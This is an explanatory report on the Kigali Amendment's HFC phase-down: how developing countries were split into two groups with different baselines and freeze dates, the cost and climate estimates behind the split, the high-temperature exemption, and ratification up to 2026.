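| Indian | 2031 | 2,417 | 15% | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

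TEAP projected how much HFC countries would consume without an amendment, subtracted what each proposal would allow, and added up the difference from the start of the controls to the end of 2050. This total measured gas put on the market, some of which would leak later or be destroyed. TEAP noted that emissions would give a more complete picture of the climate effect.

The figures understate what India's proposal could have achieved. India and the EU had both left the steps between the freeze and the final cut to later negotiation. TEAP therefore assumed that consumption would stay at the baseline until 2050 and then fall by 85 per cent in that year, and it called the resulting benefits minimums. This assumption largely explains why the EU proposal, with the earliest freeze of the four, avoided much less than the North American one.

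If the 85 per cent cut had come in equal annual steps between 2031 and 2050, India's proposal would have avoided an estimated 45 gigatonnes instead of 26. That is still about 31 gigatonnes less than the North American proposal would have avoided. The remaining gap comes from the ten-year delay and a baseline almost three times as high.

India's figure in the table of six positions, 29.7 gigatonnes, is higher than the 26.1 here, even though the 29.7 includes no cut after the freeze. For the six positions, TEAP counted only the HFC part of the baseline, because the parties had not agreed on an HCFC share. India's formal proposal included an HCFC share worth 283 million tonnes a year, and over 20 years that extra allowance is larger than a single year's cut in 2050.

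The US EPA's *Benefits of Addressing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2015) estimated the worldwide benefit of the North American proposal at 90 to 111 gigatonnes by 2050. TEAP's figures for developed and developing countries add up to 86.5 gigatonnes, slightly below that range. EPA also calculated that the 2021 freeze for Article 5 parties and the first two cuts for developed countries would deliver about 68 per cent of the total, so agreeing on the early dates would secure most of the benefit even if the parties left the rest until later.

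### Why the slower schedule would cost more

TEAP based its cost estimate on the manufacturing capacity that would exist in the year of the freeze. It assumed that the Fund would eventually pay to convert almost all of that capacity, since few factories could still use HFCs after an 85 or 90 per cent cut. A later freeze gives companies more years to build HFC-using factories that must later be converted.

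TEAP put the cost of converting production of stationary air conditioners at $11 to $15 for each kilogram of HFC used. If a country's factories used 1,000 tonnes a year, converting them would cost $11–15 million. After ten more years of 10 per cent annual growth, they would use about 2,600 tonnes, and converting them would cost $29–39 million. That is about 2.6 times as much, which is close to the gap between the two proposals' totals, as the Indian total is about 2.7 times the North American one.

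The baseline and the assumed timing of cuts also affected the cost. The EU proposal had an earlier freeze than the North American one but cost about 60 per cent more, because its baseline was higher and TEAP again assumed no cuts between the freeze and the end of the schedule. For each tonne of CO2-equivalent avoided, the Fund would pay about 5 to 7 cents under the North American proposal and 36 to 54 cents under India's. If India's cuts were evenly spaced, as described above, and the total cost stayed the same, its range would fall to about 21 to 32 cents.

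India could have argued that waiting would make conversion cheaper. TEAP used the same range of unit costs for every proposal, based on the Fund's existing guidelines, so its estimates did not allow for prices falling by the 2030s. Those unit costs would have had to be about 63 per cent lower for India's proposal to cost the Fund no more than the North American one. Such a fall is possible for a young technology, but India would have been relying on it. Part of the saving would also have depended on other countries converting first and building the market for the alternatives.

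The estimate also depends on the Fund's cut-off date for newly built capacity, which the Vienna talks left open. With an early cut-off, a late freeze would cost the Fund less than TEAP estimated, and the owners of the newer factories or their governments would have to pay the difference.

TEAP counted only what the Fund would spend, and it left out surveys, national plans, training and institutions. The plans' relative costs could be different for a national economy. Firstpost's *India's plan for reducing global warming gases would cost less* (2016) describes India's plan as the cheaper one in its title. A slow schedule can cost a country less over a fixed period if the country replaces less HFC in that time, even if it has more factories to convert in the end.

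### Growth and developed countries' own cuts

Pakistan, China and India insisted in Vienna that a phase-down must not hold back developing countries' growth. The United States answered that the HCFC component was a "cushion" meant to leave room for growth, and Canada suggested that switching to efficient equipment might even help growth. Burkina Faso and Mexico, both developing countries, objected that India's proposal would allow HFC use to grow exponentially.

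Households in hot, poor countries were only starting to buy air conditioners, so a 2017–2019 baseline would reflect how little they had been able to afford until then. But the limits applied to HFCs, and people could have more cooling without using more HFCs if manufacturers switched refrigerants. How far a freeze would restrict growth in cooling therefore depended on how soon affordable substitutes arrived, and the Gulf states and India doubted that they would arrive soon enough.

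The reluctant countries also wanted developed countries to do more first. Kuwait suggested waiting to set Article 5 baselines until developed countries had completed 70 to 80 per cent of their own phase-down. Argentina said the proposals did not respect common but differentiated responsibilities.

TEAP's figures support this demand less than its moral appeal might suggest. The four proposals would have avoided 10.0 to 12.5 gigatonnes in developed countries by 2050, which is small beside the 50-gigatonne range among the Article 5 proposals. Developing countries already accounted for just under half of HFC consumption in 2015 and made about 69 per cent of the four main HFCs. India's formal proposal was also the most lenient of the four towards developed countries. It would have frozen their consumption in 2016, but it took their baseline from 2013–2015 and gave them the largest allowance, so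 it would have avoided the least, 10.0 gigatonnes.

India later asked more of developed countries. According to Firstpost, India would accept an earlier date for developing countries if developed countries froze their consumption in 2016 and cut it by 70 per cent by 2026 or 2027. The final amendment does not require developed countries to reach that level until 2029.

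## How six positions became two groups in Kigali

Governments came to Kigali in October 2016 with six positions on the dates for developing countries (Article 5 parties) and about a week to agree on one text. The European Commission told EU environment ministers that more than 100 parties still supported a 2021 freeze, but that this level of ambition might not survive because India and, to a lesser extent, the Gulf states, China and Iran wanted later dates. The Commission's note, in the Council of the European Union's *28th Meeting of the Parties (MOP 28) to the Montreal Protocol* (2016), also described an idea, promoted by some governments, that each developing country would choose its own baseline and get money only from the date it chose.

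Under that arrangement, countries that wanted to start early would not have to wait for India, and India would lose funding if it delayed. The final deal sets different dates for different countries but has no rule that reduces funding for those that delay.

### The offer of two baselines

After two days of informal talks, delegates held their first formal session on Saturday 8 October. There Kuwait, speaking for the Article 5 parties, announced that they had agreed on two sets of baseline years, which it later named as 2020–2022 and 2024–2026. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8–10 October 2016* (2016), the offer was conditional on developed countries cutting their HFC use by 70 per cent by 2027 and excluding all HCFCs from their own baselines.

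Kuwait did not say when either group would freeze its use, how fast it would cut or which countries would belong to it. The EU, speaking for the developed countries, replied that "any option is on the table", but that the parties would have to consider how to assign countries to the groups. Saudi Arabia had strong reservations about using fixed criteria to divide countries. The final decision lists countries by name instead of setting criteria.

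Developed countries had also changed their position since Vienna. They were now willing to count 50 per cent of a developing country's HCFC baseline, up from 25 per cent. The final figure was 65 per cent.

On Monday TEAP presented its estimates of what the rival proposals would cost and achieve. Its co-chair, Bella Maranion, acknowledged that the panel had not considered whether countries might increase production to get a higher baseline, according to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). The omission was significant because one of the proposed baseline periods would not begin for another eight years. Several developed countries complained that Article 5 parties were "not putting their cards on the table", as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 October 2016* (2016) put it.

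Delegates discussed Kuwait's offer again on Tuesday. China said that Article 5 parties' positions varied widely and that two baselines would let each country choose the one that suited its circumstances. The EU said developed countries were willing to consider two tracks but needed more information. The United States asked whether the two schedules would eventually converge. Canada objected that it could not easily negotiate without knowing which countries would choose which baseline, since the climate benefit depended on those choices. Brazil replied that the Article 5 parties had not withheld anything and were still negotiating the details with one another.

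Kuwait similarly argued that Article 5 parties needed to see the developed countries' schedule before they could judge the effect on their own markets, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 October 2016* (2016). Each side was therefore waiting for the other's dates. The formal session ended soon after 1 pm, and the co-chairs cancelled the evening session so that delegates could keep talking privately.

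### How much the choice of group mattered

The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaign group, tried to answer Canada's question the next day. It used TEAP's data to compare three cases. If all developing countries took the 2020–2022 baseline, they would avoid about 64 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If they all took 2024–2026, they would avoid about 51 billion. If China took the earlier baseline and every other developing country the later one, the total would be about 59 billion, only 8 per cent below the best case.

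The Centre for Science and Environment called this loss insignificant in *Is quibbling over the 2020-22/ 2024-26 baseline for A5 parties worthwhile* (2016). It accused developed countries of using early finance and the heat exemption to isolate the countries that wanted later dates. It also suggested a clause that would let a country switch to the earlier baseline after the agreement, with better access to money and technology as a reward.

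The 59 billion figure is almost exactly the average of the other two results, weighted by China's 60 per cent share of developing countries' HFC consumption and the other countries' 40 per cent. The calculation therefore seems to assume that these shares would stay the same for 35 years. India's environment minister told the Kigali meeting that his country caused about 2 per cent of global HFC emissions, while projections cited by CEEW put its share at 7 per cent by 2050. A rising share would mean that India's delay would do more harm than the estimate suggests. On the other hand, the estimate put every developing country except China in the later group, and only ten joined it.

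China's choice alone accounted for about 8 of the 13 billion tonnes between the best and worst cases, which shows why Canada wanted countries named. On Tuesday China had said only that 2020–2025 was a reasonable timeframe. By Wednesday, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, it favoured 2020–2022.

### Near-collapse and the package deal

The two sides met separately on Wednesday. Article 5 parties reportedly agreed on two tracks that now covered freeze dates and reduction steps as well as baselines. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 October 2016* (2016) quoted one insider as saying that the talks had nearly reached "complete collapse" several times, as proposals went unanswered and former allies split.

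Ministers began speaking on Thursday. Gina McCarthy, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, urged delegates to finish that evening with an early freeze date. India's environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, listed seven issues that still needed discussion, including economic growth, patents, and the safety and cost of substitutes.

The contact group on HFCs met late that afternoon. Delegates arrived in good spirits because, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 October 2016* (2016), "a critical player" had agreed to move towards a more ambitious baseline. The report does not name the country. It could have been India, whose baseline moved furthest, or China. The group then spent 90 minutes arguing, largely about what its legal drafters were allowed to do, and adjourned without discussing the main disputes. One insider concluded that "it's over, there won't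 be an amendment", at least not in Kigali.

The breakthrough came in private on Friday. Senior officials held bilateral talks in the morning, and a small group then worked out baselines, freeze dates and reduction steps as a single package. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that more than 40 ministers were present, so negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. It did not report what was said in the bilateral talks, so the public record shows where each country started and finished, but not which offers led it to change position.

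The contact group accepted the package and finished at 9:16 pm, after its co-chairs asked delegates to speak only when necessary. The full meeting resumed at 1:01 am on Saturday and went through the text article by article, with two breaks for private talks. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment at 6:54 am, according to the timeline in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed 38th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG 38)* (2016).

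### Who gave way

India moved its freeze from 2031 to 2028 and its baseline from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026. The baseline change was the larger concession, because at 10 per cent annual growth, using the earlier years lowers the baseline's HFC component by about a third.

India may have been prepared from the start to accept a baseline earlier than 2028–2030. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the Government*, a release on the prime minister's website, announced that the cabinet had approved India's position after the Kigali meeting. That position let negotiators choose among three options for baseline years between 2024 and 2030. If they already had this freedom in Kigali, 2028–2030 was an opening bid and the agreed baseline was the earliest their mandate allowed. But the release is dated 30 November, more than six weeks after the meeting, so the cabinet may instead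 have approved a range that fitted the result.

China also changed its position, from a freeze in 2025 or 2026 to one in 2024. The Gulf states got the baseline years and freeze date they had asked for in July.

African, island and many Latin American states had wanted a freeze in 2021 but had to accept 2024. Senegal said it would have preferred an earlier date but would be flexible. After the amendment was adopted, Micronesia announced a declaration for countries that wanted to act sooner and for donors willing to support them. Some of these countries hoped to freeze their use as early as 2021. Mexico, Morocco, Fiji, Colombia and Burkina Faso were among those that backed the declaration. These countries could still cut early, but they had failed to get the same early date for the large producers.

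Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia, by contrast, had difficulty accepting a freeze as early as 2024. Indonesia's delegation had consulted its industry and had a mandate to accept a freeze in 2025, and Thailand feared that its companies would not be ready by 2024. None of the three blocked the deal, but all insisted that the meeting's report include their position. In UNEP's official version, that position is stronger than a preference for 2025, because Indonesia said it would need national consultations to decide whether it could accept 2024 at all. Cambodia and Thailand made statements to the same effect.

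Developed countries gave up little on their own schedule. Most of them kept the 2011–2013 baseline and the 10 per cent cut in 2019 that they had proposed in Vienna. They also kept an HCFC component of 15 per cent, although Kuwait's offer had called for none. The Article 5 parties had asked them to reach a 70 per cent cut by 2027 instead of 2030, and the final text requires it from 2029. The EU had been willing to do more, according to the Commission's note, but other developed countries had less flexibility.

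### How Russia and its neighbours got their own schedule

Among the developed countries, Russia and Belarus held out for easier terms. In July they had proposed a 2009–2013 baseline and a freeze in 2020 instead of a cut. In Kigali, Russia argued that bringing the amendment into force and writing the necessary regulations would take three years, so a freeze would be impossible before 2021.

By the end of the week Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had joined Russia and Belarus. The five insisted on a larger HCFC component as a condition of any agreement, and the other parties raised it from 15 to 25 per cent. They also gave the five a smaller and later first cut. Russia and Belarus also compromised by accepting a 5 per cent cut in 2020 and the same baseline years as the other developed countries.

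In the last hours Russia, on behalf of the five, also proposed that all contributions to the Multilateral Fund for HFC work be voluntary. It argued that HFCs do not deplete ozone and so fall outside the Fund's purpose. The EU, whose members provided about half of the Fund's money, rejected this. Many developing countries had agreed to an amendment only because developed countries had promised to pay, and voluntary contributions would have undermined that promise. The five, which did get an easier schedule at Kigali, withdrew the proposal but put on record that they would regard their own contributions for HFCs as voluntary.

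### What the parties traded alongside the dates

Donors tied promised funding to the dates. In September, a group of governments and philanthropists had pledged $80 million for early action and energy efficiency if the parties adopted an ambitious amendment. Norway offered to increase its support for the Fund in 2017 if developing countries accepted a sufficiently early freeze. The EU added €3 million for early projects in Latin America and the Caribbean.

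The $80 million was only about 2 per cent of $3.4 billion, TEAP's lowest cost estimate for any of the four proposals. The parties made a larger commitment in the decision that accompanied the amendment, agreeing that developed countries would provide "sufficient additional financial resources" to cover developing countries' costs. They left the amount to the Fund's three-yearly funding rounds.

The rules on what the Fund would pay for were more specific, and developing countries had already won most of them in Vienna. The decision covers patents, research and lost profits, which India had wanted, as well as compensation for workers who lose their jobs. But it limits research to work needed to adapt substitutes, and patents to cases where paying for them is necessary and cost-effective.

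The decision also deals with Saudi Arabia's worry about double conversion. A company that has already replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs can get money to switch again, even if the Fund paid for its previous conversion. The Fund's Executive Committee had two years to turn these principles into detailed guidelines and had to show the guidelines to all the parties before finalising them.

India's one demand directly about the two groups came on Friday, when the contact group discussed the funding article and India warned against discriminating between them. The co-chair asked India, the United States, the EU, Micronesia and Colombia to settle the matter among themselves. The resulting decision gives both groups the same Fund and the same list of eligible costs. Their cut-off dates for new factories differ, 2020 and 2024, but each is the first day of that group's baseline period. A Group 2 country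 therefore gets its later dates without a funding penalty, unlike under the scheme some governments had suggested before the meeting.

Group 2 got no delay on HFC-23, a potent by-product. China, with American support, proposed controlling it from January 2020, and India and Argentina offered to help draft the rule. Saudi Arabia worried that eliminating emissions would be expensive, so the United States suggested requiring plants to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable", which the others accepted. One delegate warned that their country, which UNEP does not name, could not comply without financial help. India thus accepted the early date along with a decision that the Fund should pay for reducing these emissions.

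### What the participants said they had won

The Indian government presented the outcome as a success for its negotiators. In *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the Government* (2016), it said that the agreed dates would give industries that use refrigerants enough room to grow, with "least additional cost and maximum climate benefits". The claim about growth is plausible, since India's baseline includes four more years of growth than China's. The claim about the climate is wrong. Even the Centre for Science and Environment, which supported the later dates, had calculated that they would reduce the benefit. The claim about cost is harder to judge because the government did not say whose cost it meant. TEAP had found that late schedules cost the Multilateral Fund more, as the United States pointed out in Kigali.

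The government also said that India could defer its freeze to 2030 if growth in the relevant industries passed an agreed threshold. But the decision only allows the parties to consider a deferral, and it sets no threshold.

Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy policy organisation, argued that India's 2015 proposal, the country's first acceptance of HFC controls under the Protocol, helped make the deal possible. The history of the talks supports this, since India had previously helped to prevent formal discussion of HFCs. But India's proposal also had the latest dates of the four proposals, and the parties reached agreement by moving away from those dates.

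American and European officials talked mainly about the climate. The United States called the agreement historic, and the EU said it was feasible and a good start on carrying out the Paris Agreement. John Kerry told the meeting that different baselines and schedules would recognise the differences between parties, as the Protocol had always done, although it had never done so among developing countries.

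Several participants said the amendment could avoid up to half a degree of warming, as did Hillary Clinton, then the Democratic candidate for US president, in a quote in IGSD's summary. Rwanda's environment minister, Vincent Biruta, had used the same figure when he opened the meeting on Monday, before the parties had agreed on any dates. The figure is therefore an estimate of what phasing down HFCs could achieve in general, not of the effect of the schedules the parties adopted five days later.

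Only 142 countries were represented in Kigali, although IGSD, which had campaigned for a fast phase-down, also reported that all 197 parties to the Protocol had agreed. No country there blocked the amendment, which is remarkable given that India, China and several Arab states had refused even to discuss HFCs under the Protocol in 2009. Each government then had to decide whether to ratify it.

### Why they stopped at two groups

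The number of groups was part of the bargain. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the African, island and like-minded Latin American countries agreed to the later dates partly so that there would be only two categories of Article 5 parties. Southeast Asian countries accepted an earlier freeze than they wanted to avoid blocking consensus.

A third group with a 2025 freeze would have suited Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia, and delayed their freeze by only a year. But in July China had asked for a freeze in 2025 or 2026, and it would have been hard to keep China out of the group without a test for membership. A 2021 group for the early movers would have helped the climate only a little if the biggest producers stayed outside it. These reasons are inferred from the countries' positions, and no published account of the meeting reports a debate about a third group.

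More groups would also have made Canada's difficulty worse. In Vienna the co-chair had mentioned that each country might pick any three baseline years from a range. Nobody could have estimated the climate benefit until every country had chosen. With two groups, and a list of the ten countries in one of them, the parties at least knew what they were adopting.

The split was awkward to put into law. Lawyers in the drafting group pointed out that the Protocol had never provided for groups other than Article 5 and non-Article 5 parties, so they had no earlier text to copy. They wrote the new provisions while negotiators were still settling the terms, and one lawyer admitted that the group had "speeded through everything".

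## Why these ten countries: heat, growth and bargaining power

The Kigali decision names the ten Group 2 countries but does not explain why they got later dates. The usual explanation is that they are hot. In its tenth-anniversary briefing, the Ozone Secretariat calls them "ten high-ambient-temperature countries in the Middle East and South Asia". It adds that some substitutes for HFCs worked less well in such climates, so acceptable ones would take longer to develop.

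Heat makes the switch harder. The parties also included a temperature test for a separate exemption in the same decision, but most of the countries that meet it are in Group 1.

### How heat affects air conditioners and their refrigerants

An air conditioner moves heat from a room to the outdoors. Liquid refrigerant evaporates in the indoor coil and absorbs heat from the room. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter, and the outdoor coil releases the heat as the vapour condenses back into a liquid.

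The refrigerant can only give up heat outdoors if it is hotter than the outdoor air. On a very hot day the compressor therefore has to work at a higher pressure, which takes more electricity. Each kilogram of refrigerant also absorbs less heat indoors, because more of the warm liquid turns to vapour before it reaches the indoor coil. Both problems arise when the room needs the most cooling.

The cooling an ideal machine delivers per unit of electricity equals its evaporating temperature divided by the gap between its condensing and evaporating temperatures, in kelvin. Suppose the refrigerant evaporates at 10°C (283 kelvin) and condenses at 15 degrees above the outdoor temperature. At 35°C outdoors, the gap is 40 degrees and the machine could deliver at most 7.1 units of cooling per unit of electricity. At 50°C, the gap is 55 degrees and the maximum is 5.1 units, or 27 per cent less. Real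 machines are less efficient than this, and their efficiency generally falls faster as the outdoor temperature rises.

The substitutes have different weaknesses in hot weather. Above 31°C, carbon dioxide cannot become liquid at any pressure, so a carbon dioxide system has to release its heat from a dense gas, which wastes energy. Propane condenses easily in the heat, but it is flammable, so safety standards limit how much a machine may contain for a given room size to prevent a leak from reaching an explosive concentration. In a hot climate, the same room needs a larger machine with more refrigerant, which reaches the limit sooner. HFC-32 and the blend R-454B are only mildly flammable and have looser limits.

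R-410A, the HFC blend that these gases would replace in air conditioners, is not well suited to heat either. It loses more capacity and efficiency at high temperatures than HCFC-22, the gas it replaced. Hot countries that had switched from HCFC-22 to R-410A had already accepted some loss of performance.

In early 2016, it was still unclear whether the substitutes worked well enough. *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption*, a paper from the American climate policy institute C2ES, listed their cooling capacity and efficiency in high heat as a critical concern for the negotiators.

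That concern is weaker now. The *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni, 2024) found that most refrigeration and air-conditioning uses had lower-warming options, and that Group 2 countries were already adopting several. Isobutane was widespread in household refrigerators in most of these countries. HFC-32 and R-454B were spreading in small and large air conditioners, though propane was still rare there. HFC-32 is an HFC, but it has about a third of R-410A's warming effect.

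In their review, Carvalho and colleagues also compared Group 2 with other developing countries and found no difference in the commercial availability, cost or environmental soundness of the substitutes. Group 2 differed only on whether a refrigerant was "technically proven", which in practice meant whether local companies and buyers would accept it. Those companies and buyers had doubts about performance in heat, but also about a lack of safety tests, spare parts and training, which are problems in cooler countries too.

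The Ozone Secretariat reports that extra compressors and other design changes have improved carbon dioxide systems in warm climates, but it still lists performance in high heat as a barrier for air conditioning. Kuwait raised a problem that no choice of refrigerant will solve, telling a 2024 meeting that the roof is often too hot for technicians to work on when equipment leaks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–12 July 2024* (2024).

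### The heat exemption

The parties dealt with heat through a separate exemption, which they negotiated before they divided the developing countries. Saudi Arabia proposed text on an exemption for hot countries in Dubai in 2015, as Eco-Business' *MOP concludes with hope to bring amendment to phase down HFCs* reported. The parties agreed on one in principle in April 2016, including a definition of a hot country. In Kigali the lawyers only had to turn the agreed terms into legal text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. So the Gulf states had already been promised relief for air conditioners in hot climates when Kuwait offered two sets of baseline years that October.

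To qualify for the exemption, a country must have a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C for at least two months a year, over ten consecutive years. This temperature is calculated from daily highs averaged over the country's whole area. The country must also be on a list of 34 countries in an appendix and notify the Secretariat at least a year before its freeze. The table compares the exemption with Group 2 membership, using the Ozone Secretariat's text of Decision XXVIII/2.

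| | Group 2 | Heat exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Ten named countries | Countries that pass the temperature test and are on the list of 34 |
| What it covers | All HFC uses | Three types of air conditioner |
| What it changes | Baseline, freeze and later cuts | Takes the exempt equipment out of the HFC limits |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely, unless the parties change it | Four years from the freeze, then renewable |
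| Support from the Multilateral Fund | Yes, with a later cut-off date for new factories | None for the exempted amounts |

The three types are multi-split systems, in which one outdoor unit serves several indoor ones, and two kinds of ducted system. Ordinary household air conditioners, which have one indoor unit and no ducts, are not included. TEAP reassesses the substitutes every four years and can recommend adding equipment to the list or removing it.

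The exemption also offers some relief from the older HCFC limits. If a country exceeded those limits in 2025 or 2026 because of HCFC-22 used in the exempt equipment, the parties would postpone judging its compliance, provided it asked for the delay and kept to the HCFC schedule in other sectors.

These narrow terms follow the Protocol's usual practice. C2ES noted that earlier exemptions had been limited in scope and time, and that governments accepted strict schedules partly because such exemptions existed. Group 2 membership is much broader because it also gives a country extra time for refrigerators, foams and car air conditioning, where outdoor heat may matter little or not at all.

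### Hot countries outside Group 2

Nine of the ten Group 2 countries, all but India, are on the exemption's list. The other 25 countries on the list are in Group 1: 22 African states, Jordan, Syria and Turkmenistan. Chad, Mali, Niger and Sudan all pass the temperature test, but their freeze date is four years earlier than Qatar's.

India does not pass the temperature test, although Carvalho and colleagues pointed out that parts of it get hot enough to need specially suited equipment. The test averages temperatures over a country's whole area, so India's mountains count along with its plains. A test that counted hot regions, or weighted temperatures by population, might include India. But it could also bring in more of Group 1, since China and Mexico have very hot regions too. It would still include most of the African countries, so changing the temperature test would not produce Group 2's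 ten members.

The African states had wanted an even earlier freeze than Group 1's, so they were not trying to join Group 2. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the ten as "opting for" the later baseline. If governments largely chose their own group, heat was one of several things they could consider, and many hot countries preferred an early start to a delay.

Manufacturing may help explain the different choices. Most Group 2 countries have companies that make cooling equipment, and India also makes compressors and motors. These companies would have to redesign products and refit factories. A country that imports nearly all its air conditioners has fewer factories to protect and more reason to worry that exporters will send it obsolete models.

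### Who has used the heat exemption

Eight Group 1 countries told the Secretariat they intended to use the exemption: Benin, Chad, Egypt, Eritrea, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Nigeria and Senegal. All eight withdrew between July 2024 and September 2025, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption*. Senegal withdrew because it wanted money from the Fund for its phase-down plan. Nigeria withdrew after considering how the exemption would affect approval of its plan. Benin found while preparing its plan that it did not need the exemption. The Secretariat gives no reason for the other five.

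The loss of funding therefore influenced at least one country's decision, and probably Nigeria's too. The withdrawals could mean that substitutes now work well enough in hot countries, as Benin's explanation suggests, or that poor countries still needed the exemption but needed the money more. The freeze is also the least demanding stage of the schedule, so an exemption was worth less in 2024 than it would be after a 30 or 50 per cent cut.

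Group 1 countries may not be able to request the exemption then, because the decision requires notice before the freeze and describes later notices only as extensions. However, the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* says that the Central African Republic and Mauritania, which ratified the amendment last year, could still request it.

Group 2 countries cannot use the exemption until their freeze in 2028, and must notify the Secretariat by the start of 2027. The Secretariat's page lists no notices from them. Losing Fund support should not deter the United Arab Emirates, which takes no money from the Fund. India cannot use the exemption unless the parties add it to the list.

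Governments still cite heat when they ask for funding. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia, India, Kuwait, Bahrain, Lebanon and Malaysia stressed that phasing down HFCs is difficult, especially in hot countries, and asked for adequate funding, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). India, Lebanon and Malaysia are not on the exemption's list.

### Growth in cooling

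Expected growth is a stronger argument for India than heat, because so many Indian households had yet to buy an air conditioner. The growth argument fits some of the ten countries better than others. Carvalho and colleagues had HFC figures for only three of them. India's consumption rose 37 per cent between the two years for which they had data, from 41.8 to 57.2 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Pakistan's rose 27 per cent, from 7.4 to 9.5 million tonnes. Oman's barely changed, from 2.0 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.1 million in 2022. These years include the pandemic, so they are a poor guide to long-term trends.

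HFC consumption per head differs even more than growth rates do. India, with about 1.4 billion people, used roughly 40 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per head, while Oman, with fewer than 5 million, used more than 400. The later baseline gives India room to add cooling that its people do not yet have. But if Oman's consumption stays nearly flat, the country will gain little from the later baseline and end with a lower permanent limit than it would have had in Group 1.

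Fast growth was also common outside Group 2. In 2016, sales of room air conditioners were rising about as quickly in China and Brazil, which are both in Group 1, as in India.

### The review that could have delayed the freeze

The parties did explicitly link one concession, Group 2's possible two-year compliance deferral, to growth. But Decision XXVIII/2 does not define the growth threshold or specify which sectors are relevant, which years to compare, or whether growth means appliance sales, HFC use or something else.

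This condition was about growth, but the parties asked TEAP to review technology, so Carvalho and colleagues described the available substitutes. They did not assess national markets or judge whether Group 2 countries could make particular cuts by particular dates, and they left any change in the schedule to the parties. They could not have applied a growth threshold to the whole group because they had no HFC data for seven of its members. By April 2024, only India and the United Arab Emirates in the group had ratified the amendment.

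The possible deferral was on the agenda when the parties met in Bangkok that autumn, but they neither granted it nor set a threshold (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10* notes that there could be "considerable demand" for cooling equipment in "several" Group 2 countries, which is weaker than a finding that the whole group is growing quickly. To help the ten prepare for the freeze, the parties asked TEAP to report on barriers, safety standards, supply chains and costs. The report is due at the end of 2026, which leaves the parties a year to discuss it before the freeze.

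They could still agree on a deferral in 2027, but without a threshold they would be negotiating a new concession rather than applying a rule they had already made.

A threshold would have been hard to design. Growth in HFC use up to 2026 already raises a Group 2 country's ceiling by raising its baseline. If that growth also delayed the freeze, the country would benefit twice, and its government would have less reason to restrain HFC use. Measuring appliance sales instead would avoid part of this problem, because sales can grow while manufacturers switch to other refrigerants.

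### Income

Income does not explain how the Protocol divides developing countries, though it gives them all more time partly because they have less money. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates have a later freeze than Chad, Mali and Niger, even though the first three are among the world's richest countries per head and the other three are among the poorest.

In Kigali, the United Arab Emirates, backed by Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, asked for help finding HFC substitutes suited to its climate. A hot climate is a reasonable argument for technical help, but poorer hot countries could make the same argument more forcefully.

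### The power to hold up a deal

The freeze date a government asked for in July 2016 predicts its group much better than temperature, growth or income does. The eight countries that wanted a freeze in 2028 or later (India, Iran and the six Gulf states) all ended up in Group 2, joined only by Iraq and Pakistan. The temperature test selects 34 countries, of which only nine are in Group 2.

Countries differed in how much the agreement would lose if they stayed out. India's cooling market was going to grow enormously, and India and Saudi Arabia hold some of the largest stocks of refrigerant in existing equipment after China, according to the Ozone Secretariat's account of 2022 data. An agreement without Chad would have lost very little. Asking for a later date was not enough to get a country into Group 2, since Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia asked and are in Group 1. Every government could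 object, so that ability was not enough either.

Russia and its four neighbours won their easier schedule without any argument about heat, which shows that bargaining power could be enough by itself.

Heat still mattered for the Gulf states. It gave them a good reason to want more time and other governments a respectable reason to agree. For India, growth and cost mattered more. But some Group 1 countries had the same concerns, so the size of the ten countries' markets probably decided whose objections the others had to meet. This is an inference, because no public record explains how the negotiators drew up the list.

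### Names or criteria

Listing countries by name suited this kind of bargain because negotiators didn't have to find a criterion that included India and Oman but excluded Chad and China, or wait for growth figures to see who qualified. But a Group 1 country in circumstances similar to those of the listed countries has no basis for claiming the later dates.

The heat exemption combines a temperature test with a list of countries in an appendix. A country that warms enough to pass the test must still persuade the parties to add it to the list. It could support its case with public climate records, which other governments can check, and a government cannot raise its country's temperature to qualify. A growth threshold would have been much easier to manipulate, because governments report their own HFC consumption and have some control over how fast it grows.

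## What ten years of the tiers have shown

### Who has joined

By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). China joined in June 2021 and the United States in October 2022. Most of Group 2 took longer, as the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) show:

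| Group 2 country | Joined the amendment |
|---|---|
| India | 27 September 2021 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 April 2024 |
| Bahrain | 1 July 2024 |
| Kuwait | 4 November 2024 |
| Oman | 8 November 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 September 2025 |
| Pakistan | 22 October 2025 |
| Iran, Iraq, Qatar | Still outside in November 2026 |

When Group 1's freeze began in January 2024, India was the only Group 2 country that had joined. The others had little reason to hurry, since they faced no ceiling until 2028. But the IIR points out that a party's dates stay the same whenever it ratifies, so Nepal, Mauritania and the Central African Republic, which ratified in 2025, joined under a freeze that had begun in 2024.

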